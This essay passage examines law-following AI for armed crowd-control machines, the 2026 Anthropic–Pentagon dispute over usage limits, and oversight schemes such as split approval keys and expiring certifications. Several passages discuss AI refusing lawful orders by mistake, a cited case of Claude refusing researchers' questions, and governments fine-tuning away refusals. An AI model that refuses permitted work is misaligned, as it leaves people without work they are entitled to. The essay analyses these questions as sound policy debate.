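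A signed and publicly announced machine might still obey an order to fire on peaceful marchers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". It mainly covers future systems that do expert work through computers, but the idea could extend to a model that directs armed machines.

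O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier writers often imagined, because current AI models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, follow changes to it and consult a lawyer in a hard case. The law would impose duties on the agent itself and require its makers to design it to meet them. They argue that this matters most in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state after they break the law.

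O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that somebody should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them government power. For a crowd-control machine, examiners could issue unlawful orders in exercises, such as an order to gas a peaceful march because of its slogans, and see whether it refused. They would also need to give it lawful but unpleasant orders, because a machine that refused every order would pass the first test.

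Law-following AI would restore some of the protection that comes from soldiers' willingness to refuse orders, because once deployed it might refuse to shoot people who posed no threat. It would not restore the delay that comes from soldiers' lack of skill at crowd control. It could be ready for a protest in minutes, and it would go if the order was lawful, which under the Insurrection Act it often would be.

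Disputed orders are harder to handle. In Los Angeles in 2025, a machine built to defer to the government's lawyers would have accepted crowd control as lawful, while one that followed its own reading of the law might have overruled an elected government on a question still before the courts. A safer design would refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, the standard the UN principles use for officers. It would prevent a massacre of peaceful marchers, but not a deployment that a court later found illegal.

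*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes legal compliance in this proposal as an objective ranked above the agent's others. Nobody has shown that training can keep it ranked there. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may not follow the law by default. A government that holds the model's weights could also fine-tune away an agent's refusals. Forethought lists basic open questions, including which laws agents should follow and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one.

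### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic lost Pentagon business over limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, the company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

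The talks failed, and in late February Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He did so formally on 3 March under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. The company sued. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked a wider ban on government use of its products.

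On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm.

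A model that stopped working during a battle could get soldiers killed, and there are good reasons for an elected government, not a company, to decide how an army fights. But a model's refusals can protect the public from an abusive government only if that government cannot easily switch them off. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety limits. Seventeen former national security officials later warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

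The ruling leaves room for law-following AI. A law-following model would in principle refuse only unlawful uses, so it could still serve "all lawful uses", whereas Anthropic's limits could block uses that the law allows. In practice the model would sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake, and a supplier might leave the refusals out rather than risk losing its contracts. Congress could make that less likely by requiring the refusals in every model the military buys.

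The Pentagon dropped Claude and made a deal with OpenAI. Irion, in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, objected to the focus on domestic surveillance because it left people in other countries as legitimate targets. A limit on domestic surveillance could help protesters whom the government wanted to identify, but it would not stop a machine from using force against them. A contract clause that forbids only what Pentagon policy already forbids also weakens whenever the Pentagon changes its policy.

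In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

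### Who would hold the keys

All these safeguards are weak if the government that wants to change a machine's role also controls the approval. Suppliers are unlikely to provide an independent check, because Trump's June memorandum calls for contracts that bar them from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

Congress could give one key to a judge and another to the governor of the state where the machines would go. A president would probably argue that this interfered with his command of the armed forces, and he might win. Congress would have a stronger legal case if it used its control of spending to buy only machines that could not carry lethal weapons inside the country. A president could still order engineers to modify them, but that would take time and involve more people.

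Needing many people's cooperation can also slow down a good decision, such as Throckmorton's order to unload rifles in Detroit. A system of keys could avoid this by letting one officer disarm a machine or send it home, while requiring several signatures to arm it for use near a crowd.

### Emergencies and routine use

Any government will want the power to waive the rules in an emergency. If rioters are setting fire to occupied buildings, people could die during a delay. But officials can stretch the definition of an emergency, and a general power to grant exemptions can make a prohibition optional. In autumn 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver. The officer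 cannot waive the law, which is a good reason to put the most important limits in a statute.

A statute could let unarmed machines go at once to film fires or guide people out. It could let armed ones skip the waiting period only under an exemption that expired after three days unless a judge renewed it. A state that still has enough police and soldiers can send them during the wait, so the delay need not leave people without help. If it replaced most of them with machines, it would face much more pressure to waive the wait.

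A certified domestic mode could also make armed machines at protests look normal. A president could point to the certificate as proof that they were safe, and a city that had seen them at one march might object less at the next. Critics of the Guard reaction forces have the same worry. But refusing to certify machines would not stop a government from using untested ones unless the law also banned them.

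Certification would do less to encourage routine use if it covered only specific tasks and expired after each deployment. For example, examiners could approve a drone to broadcast escape routes without approving it to drop gas. They could also publish how often it misidentified people in tests, so that residents could debate that error rate before the drone flew over them.
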